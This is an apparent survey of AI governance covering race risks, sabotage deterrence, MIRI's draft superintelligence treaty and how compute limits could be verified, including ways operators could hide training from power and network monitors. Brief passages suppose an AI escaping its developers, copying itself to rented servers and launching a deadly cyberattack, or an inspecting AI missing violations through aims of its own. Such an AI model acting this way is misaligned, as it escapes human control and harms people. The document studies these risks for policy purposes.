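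One consequence is a danger of war. An advantage is decisive only if it cancels the rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, hoping that a limited attack will lead to only a limited war. Katzke and Futerman cited a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

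The United States could avoid that danger if China didn't recognize what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but the power and construction required would make that hard. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the model, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

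Losing control is also more likely under the racers' assumptions. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such a jump, and an AI that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

Even if the United States won the race and its superintelligence was obedient, the victory might end the American democracy that the race's supporters wanted to protect. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country.

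Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race was a trust dilemma. In their example, each state scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Cooperating is then the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to cooperate, so they argued that verification could be "far from perfect". In the first game above, with a 30% risk, that threshold was 64%, so the case for accepting weak verification depends on how bad one thinks a race would be.

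Katzke and Futerman also explained why arms control is rare. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see its military secrets. Agreements work best when a technology's military use is easy to tell from its civilian use, and when the economy doesn't depend on the technology. They thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet rely on its product. That is less convincing in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence are training general models that they both sell to the public and use for AI research, so there may never be a separate project to inspect.

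The most serious objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument comes from one of their own examples. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If it considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so it builds. Katzke and Futerman would answer, correctly, that an agreement could reduce the 20%. But a government that trusts its engineers more than its rival is not making a logical mistake by racing, and persuading it to stop would require changing its estimate of one of the two risks.

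### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence meant to avoid relying on trust. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

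The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, states have to stop a rival's project before it is complete, because a rival that already had superintelligence might have nothing left to fear.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that MAIM already described the great powers' position, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They expected a moratorium to fail without the threat of sabotage, because militaries want the dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger a halt, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

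In the first game, this could work even though both states think superintelligence is fairly safe. With a 5% risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 90. Suppose a state whose project is sabotaged ends up with 40, because it loses its data centres but avoids war. A state then prefers to hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a 60% chance of finding and wrecking the project in time. MAIM's main attraction compared with Katzke and Futerman's argument is that neither side has to fear superintelligence itself.

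This kind of deterrence takes work to keep stable. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the plan calls for the United States and China to communicate, develop ways to sabotage each other's projects, put data centres in rural areas where an attack wouldn't kill civilians, and watch each other closely. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that the plan assumes there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent anything smarter than humans.

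The strongest objection to MAIM is that rival powers may not be able to detect when a project is nearing superintelligence. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers objects that these counts alone probably don't show how close a project is. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends the plan, says the main danger is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that is fully autonomous rather than merely assisted by AI. In practice, assisted research becomes autonomous gradually. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's own data and staff, could estimate only roughly how much the company had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge quickly and from outside, and its answer could decide whether there is a war. It could act too early and bomb an ordinary company, or act too late for the threat to have been any use.

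Wildeford and Delaney warned in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that such confrontations could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules would be much less clear. Better security could make the confrontations worse. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. They also doubted that deterrence could stop AI for good, though they preferred rivals slowing each other down to both speeding up. MAIM may be most useful for gaining time to arrange something more orderly.

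### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

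Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the Statement set no time limit and concerned only superintelligence. It didn't say how far short of superintelligence developers had to stop, so people who wanted to stop immediately and people who wanted to stop at AGI could both sign it. That made it easy to support, but left others to settle the hard question of where to stop.

Critics mostly said that a ban was unworkable. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote him as writing that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but that was not the proposal in the Statement.

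### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers drafted an international ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, and to keep the halt in place for decades if necessary. It could end once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

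The treaty would be open to every country, but the United States and China would start as the only members of its Executive Council, which could add others. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that managed the details. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

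**Limits on training.** The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
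| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the cap that Aguirre proposed two years earlier. Scher and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations in late 2025 would achieve about as much as 9 × 10^24 in late 2023, so the two proposals would have stopped AI at nearly the same level.

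Owners would also have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of them would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. People could keep using existing models, but countries would have to show that their large clusters weren't training new ones.

**Limits on research.** A cap on computing power would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts work on more capable general models, more efficient training, better AI chips, and training spread across many hidden sites. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, could continue. Scher and colleagues admitted that banning research was normally a bad idea, but thought it was feasible here because the leading AI companies employed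 only about 5,000 researchers in total.

**Non-members.** Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and diplomacy. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to retaliate. An attack would have to be proportionate and stop when the threat was gone, and the attacker could not use it to take territory. Scher and colleagues thought global enforcement was essential. They estimated that an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement with no enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.

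A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires only 90 days' notice.

Scher and colleagues also argued against delaying a pause. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also gives countries time to build secret data centres and spread chips more widely. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models did enough research to make controlling their use urgent. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development.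 A government that adopted the draft now would probably have to restrict how people use today's models, which supports the case against waiting but also makes the draft out of date.

The authors accepted that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign. Even if both were, the council would have a serious weakness, because inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the council agreed by consensus. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could block both the inspection and a finding that it had broken the treaty. American intelligence might still find the evidence, but the United States would then have to let the matter go or attack. Between its two most important members, the treaty could therefore work much like MAIM. It would still be an improvement, since both sides would know where most of the chips were and would have agreed on what counted as a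 violation.

### A war threat after AGI

Scher and Thiergart (2024) had earlier described, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, how an agreement might be reached quickly. In their scenario, an American company working with the US government develops AI in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use the system to make AI far more intelligent than people, and threatens war unless the United States slows down.

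To avoid a war that might become nuclear, the United States and China reach an agreement that applies mostly to the United States. China checks that American development is moving slowly, while the United States has little to check in China because China has few chips. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart thought this future was plausible, though not the most likely. Early 2026 passed without such a system or threat. The story still shows how a trailing country might get a deal after AGI, when the leader would otherwise have little reason to stop.

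In the first game, a leader with a 90% chance of winning and a 5% fear of losing control expects a payoff of about 80 from the race and 60 from a deal. If war is as bad as losing control, an 11% chance that China will carry out its threat of war is enough to make the leader accept the deal. But the threat is hard to believe, because China expects about 5 from losing the race and −100 from a war, and so would be better off backing down. It might instead threaten a limited strike on data centres and hope that the Americans don't escalate. An agreement that depends on each side correctly guessing how far the other will escalate could easily fail.

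In another of their stories, an AI system escapes its developers, copies itself to rented computers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Other countries shut it down, and the United States and China then agree to limit training. Both sides have come to fear AI, which makes the deal easier to keep. But nobody can plan on a survivable disaster that frightens governments into changing policy.

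### How long nuclear agreements took

Scher and colleagues took many of their provisions from nuclear treaties, which are also the best evidence of how quickly rivals can agree to limit a weapon that both consider decisive.

| Agreement | Main negotiations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946, with deadlock by 1948 | Failed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 to 1963 | Ended American, Soviet and British tests above ground, but allowed underground ones |
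| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 to 1968, in force from 1970 | Has 191 parties; India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea left |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969 to 1972 | Froze missile launchers and limited missile defences; the United States left the latter in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981 to 1987 | Eliminated a class of missiles; the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations |
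| START I | 1982 to 1991, in force from 1994 | Limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads; expired in 2009 |

The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to a deal after one country has reached AGI. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

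The Americans and the Soviets each had a sensible reason to refuse. The Americans would have lost their advantage before they could be sure the Soviets were complying, and the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors while the Americans stayed armed. MIRI's draft avoids the quarrel over the veto by giving one to both powers, which is why its rules are so hard to enforce against either of them.

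The treaties that succeeded mostly came later, when both superpowers had large arsenals and satellites to count them with. Neither expected to win outright by holding out. The treaties also limited weapons that both sides already understood, and left out what neither could check, such as underground tests in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, while most other countries gave up the option of building them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and some confidence that their neighbours would do the same.

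These agreements could also survive some cheating and the absence of some states. The world has lived with four more nuclear-armed states than the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Scher and colleagues argued that a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be comparable to a full nuclear war, so their treaty could not tolerate even one failure, a much higher standard than any of these agreements has met.

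The successful negotiations in the table took between two and a half and nine years, whereas the interval between AGI and superintelligence may last several months to a few years. Governments can sometimes finish a negotiation quickly. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened all three governments, American, Soviet and British negotiators settled the test ban in about ten days. But their governments had already been discussing a ban for nearly five years, and knew which parts they could verify and which they would have to leave out.

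## 2025 to 2026: how a limit on AI development could be verified

Governments that wanted to limit AI would have to know what they could detect, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did. Inspectors would need to find out where large stocks of AI chips are and what those chips are running. Some forbidden research might need very few chips, so inspectors would also have to watch the people, and increasingly the AI systems, that could do it.

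### How many chips it takes to break a limit

MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, bans those above 10^24, and lets clusters of up to 16 H100s go undeclared. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long so few chips would take to reach the two limits.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, and a well-run project might achieve half of that. Sixteen of them then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the time to reach the first limit is

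10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The second limit is a hundred times higher, and reaching it takes two years. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a limit of 10^27 operations. The calculation assumes that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones, so the times shown for large clusters are slightly too short.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 | How the site looks from outside |
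|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Nothing to see |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Usually recognisable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Very hard to hide |

A data centre with 10,000 chips could break the MIRI limit in little more than a day. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to prevent that, so the draft provides for continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues also planned for governments to register the largest clusters first: those with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 operations.

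A higher limit is much easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists the cap in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* as 10^27 operations. Breaking that cap within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s. But a training run of that size produces a far more capable model than a lower limit would allow.

### Finding the chips

Governments would start with a register of chips. Under the MIRI draft, they would list the type, number and location of all chips in declared clusters, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could compare the register with sales records and what they found on site. Nobody keeps such a register for the whole world, though manufacturers and distributors hold much of the information. A register would expose less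 sensitive information than an inspection, but it would not by itself reveal chips that a government deliberately left out.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten thought governments could track every new chip from the factory to the data centre, and could halt production at any factory where tracking failed. They considered only the technical side. China is building its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors could enter its factories only with Beijing's consent.

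Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more work. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 is enough for a cluster of the largest size in the table.

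**Inspections.** Confirming that the register is accurate requires on-site inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rated these as highly effective and already established, but also intrusive and expensive. Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers, but they should also check that the machines work. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers.

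Video inspection costs less and disrupts the owner less, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do unexpected things, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Another possibility is to pick chips at random and require their owners to deliver them to a nearby embassy within a day or two. A chip smuggled to another continent would probably not arrive in time. Avellar and Grunewald expected this method to be highly effective, though nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls. Data centres already remove faulty chips routinely, so the extra work would be small.

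A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and measuring how long it takes to receive a reply signed with the chip's secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for the industry.

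This method reveals little except location, but it works only when the chip is running and connected, so it cannot locate a chip stored in a warehouse or on a ship. If the calculation assumes ordinary network speeds, unusually fast private lines can make a chip seem closer than it is. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can also imitate it from elsewhere, and Scher and colleagues doubted that today's chips could keep their keys safe from a determined state.

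**Secret sites.** Registers and location checks work best on declared chips. To find a secret data centre, governments would rely on satellites, electricity records, spies and informants. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and normally has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's.

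Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, so someone still has to visit the site. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 chips, is typical of millions of ordinary businesses.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Such a site could reach 10^24 operations in three hours to just over a day. Finding secret sites is therefore the weakest part of any agreement with a low limit, and most of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared focused more on sites inspectors already know about.

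The IAEA learned the same lesson in Iraq, where its inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, each within 24 hours of a council-approved request. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows short-notice inspections, which no country can refuse, but no member has ever asked for one.

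### Checking what the chips are running

The same chips can run existing models and train new ones, so inspectors have to tell the two uses apart. During training, chips repeatedly adjust the model and exchange large amounts of data about the adjustments. They exchange much less data when running a finished model. The difference shows up in electricity use and network traffic.

**Electricity.** The best test result so far comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model. A program learned the patterns of this permitted work and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188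 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

In earlier tests, researchers had instead taught a program to recognise training from examples. These programs did well on ordinary training, but in one test detection fell to 43% when training was disguised in a way the program had not seen. Kimpson's method avoids this problem because it needs no examples of cheating, but it does need a recording of only permitted work. An operator could secretly train a model while inspectors made that recording. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one form of disguised training. The alarm still went off for undisguised training, so a simple test of the equipment would not have exposed the trick.

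The sensor reads no data, which makes it less intrusive than inspecting code, though someone has to attach it to each chip and keep the owner from touching it. Kimpson tested it on one chip with a very small model, and did not test it against an opponent who adapted to the alarm. He got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips.

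It is harder to work out from electricity use how much computation has taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. In measurements on A100 chips, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) That is a theoretical worst case, but a schedule designed to cheat did hide at least 41%.

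Kimpson and colleagues reduced the worst case to 5.9% with the strictest additional checks, such as repeating the declared work under the same conditions. If the same figure held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the work of about 590 chips, enough to reach 10^24 operations in 20 days.

A single power meter for the whole building would be the least intrusive option, but other loads can easily be made to look like training. In tests for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five loads that imitated the power pattern of training without training a model all registered as training. An operator could run such decoys until inspectors stopped trusting the meter's readings.

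**Networks.** Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by limiting how fast chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggested dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the data that large training runs exchange. Operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, a single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 operations in about three months. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need another check inside them. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections.

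*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that records all data entering and leaving a data centre. The device gives inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of each piece, while the operator keeps the original. Inspectors can later ask for randomly chosen originals, check them against the fingerprints and confirm in a secure facility that the declared work would have produced them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

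Both sides can watch the device without trusting a common processor, so neither needs to buy the other's chips. It reveals little until inspectors ask for something. It can't detect hidden training that stays inside the building, though it should make the resulting model hard to send out over the network. Someone would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but expected a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

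An operator could record everything its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of that work to see whether the results match. Inspectors would only need to prove that any unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden training run.

That is still a demanding standard when the limit is low. One H100 would take 11,691 days, or about 280,000 hours, to perform 10^24 operations. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of them to rule out a single hidden run spread over the year. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the whole site could not reach it in a year, so inspectors could rule out a violation in that time without any records.

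Repeating work also means showing inspectors the model and its training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart proposed repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but nobody has built one. Cryptographic proofs might eventually show, without revealing the model, that an operator trained it as declared, but for now they are far too slow. The training test in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) covered a single step on a small network, whereas training a large model takes a great many steps on a much larger one.

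A small security processor, sealed in the same case as an AI chip, could count the chip's operations, report its location or stop it from joining a forbidden run. Such processors could eventually replace much of the monitoring from outside. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no working prototype of such a counter exists. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw little progress and considered two to five more years realistic. Governments might also refuse to install a device that would let a rival switch off their military computers.

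Until such technology is ready, inspectors would have to live near the data centres. Scher and Thiergart argued that physical access could often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can watch the cables, install cameras and seal the racks. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. A limit on known data centres is therefore enforceable now if governments accept the intrusion and lost income. Better devices would mainly make enforcement cheaper and more acceptable.

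### Research that needs few chips

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are difficult to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two widely used models, came from work on fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft lets people own 16 without telling anyone. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually want more chips, which would make them easier to find.

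Scher listed 28 ways to check on research and thought that whistleblowers and intelligence services offered the best chance of finding a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Governments could set up these rewards quickly, and they would intrude little on everyone else. They work best against projects that employ many people, since a small and loyal team may have nobody willing to talk.

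Intelligence services already watch foreign laboratories and would continue to do so whatever the terms of an agreement. Arms control treaties since SALT I have allowed such monitoring and forbidden the parties to interfere with it. The services could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. But AI research has a much smaller physical footprint than a nuclear programme, so they would have less to look for.

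Inspectors could also interview AI researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can already question staff at the sites they visit. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can do important AI research, few enough to interview many of them. An official from each researcher's own country could attend to prevent abuse. Skilled liars could still deceive their interviewers. Scher suggested research into better lie detectors, but today's are not reliable enough for screening.

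Known AI companies are easier to supervise. Inspectors could work inside them, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power stations since 1978, and AI programs could search their code for forbidden experiments. Companies already use such programs to find bugs, though nobody has adapted them to enforce a treaty. Inspectors could also check every declared training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team with a better algorithm would be tempted to use it on a large monitored cluster, where inspectors would detect it. The check would miss a team that had enough secret chips of its own.

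Scher guessed that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He called the figure speculative. He also warned that governments could use the same monitoring to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science. Searching offices and tracking researchers' jobs would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and democratic governments would have trouble defending these measures unless the public believed the danger was real.

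### If the limit begins only at AGI

Waiting until AGI to impose a limit has some advantages for inspectors. Such a limit could allow larger training runs than MIRI's limit would, so anyone who wanted to exceed it would need a larger and more visible site. Manufacturers would also have time to put location checks and security processors into new chips.

Better algorithms would erode the first advantage. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, work that takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. If AI researchers tripled the pace of that progress, the same drop would take about two years. Single discoveries can also cause sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven.

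The same trend affects the permitted clusters. A model that would take 16 H100s two years to train today would take them about eight months after one year of progress, and 27 days after three. By then, governments would have to cut the undeclared allowance from 16 chips to less than one to keep the training time at two years. Inspectors would then have to check ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues considered unacceptable even if it were possible. An agreement that begins at AGI would therefore need strict limits on research, which AI would already have made much easier.

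After AGI, inspectors would also have to know what existing models were working on, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Companies already scan users' requests for attempts to make biological weapons, and could scan for AI research too. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the scan covered every chip, or that nobody had disguised the requests. One alternative is to let chips run only approved models, but similar locks on films and music have a poor record.

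A model is also easy to copy, so if a government steals one before the agreement begins, inspectors can't count the copies as they can count chips. Scher thought that company security was unlikely to withstand a well-funded state. Until AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs both scarce experts and chips, and either can expose it. After that, it may need only chips and a stolen model. Such a project would have few human employees who could inform on it, and interviewing the world's leading researchers would reveal nothing because none of them would be involved.

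AI would help the inspectors too. It could read a company's entire code and report only the violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a human auditor could. It could also review more satellite images and sales records than any agency has staff for. Monitoring AIs that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. Scher and Thiergart suggested that countries might agree to build models that refuse to help break the treaty. They thought this was feasible for the models of 2024 but might be very hard for more capable ones.

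However, both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. The AI might also miss violations because it had been tricked or had aims of its own. It would be most useful at declared sites, where it could access the code and chips. It would have no such access at a secret site, where a cheating project would benefit most from its own AI. On balance, waiting until AGI seems to make it more difficult to detect secret sites, which is already the hardest part of verification.

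Governments that prefer to wait before limiting AI could still prepare to verify a limit. They could register new chips, reward informants and jointly test monitoring equipment without slowing AI down. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of development, and superintelligence may follow AGI in less than the two to five years that secure chip devices would take.

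## Early 2026: the case for reaching AGI quickly and pausing there

In 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wanted superintelligence to be safe but also to arrive soon enough for people now alive to benefit. They left open how much delay a given gain in safety was worth. Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which meant developing AGI quickly and then holding it back for some months or a few years while researchers made it safer.

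Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. On this stance, human extinction is eight billion deaths, nearly all of people who would have died within a century anyway. An impersonal stance also counts everyone who might live later, so on that stance extinction is far worse. Bostrom had mostly argued from the impersonal stance in earlier work. He did not say that the person-affecting one was correct, and he left the impersonal analysis for a possible later paper. He also left out questions he called "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds and whether the world is a simulation.

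Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will do so later if nobody operates. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but may die first. Some opponents of superintelligence had instead compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom found this misleading because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

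### The launch rule

Bostrom began with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose people have L₀ years left on average without superintelligence and L₁ years with it. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it gives people (1 − x)L₁ years on average. That is more than L₀ as long as

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

He put L₀ at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). For L₁, he assumed that superintelligence would lead to a cure for ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year. If it never rose, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The break-even risk is then

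1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even risk rises further if life after the launch is also better, and falls if the cure adds fewer years.

| Average remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Because L₁ is an average, the 97% also depends on nearly everyone getting the treatment. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest lived as long as before, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. If only one person in a hundred got it, the break-even risk would be 25%. At that risk, most people would be accepting a one-in-four chance of death for no extra years, even though average life expectancy would not fall.

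Bostrom later told a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The rule shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. It also leaves out the most useful option, launching later when the risk is lower.

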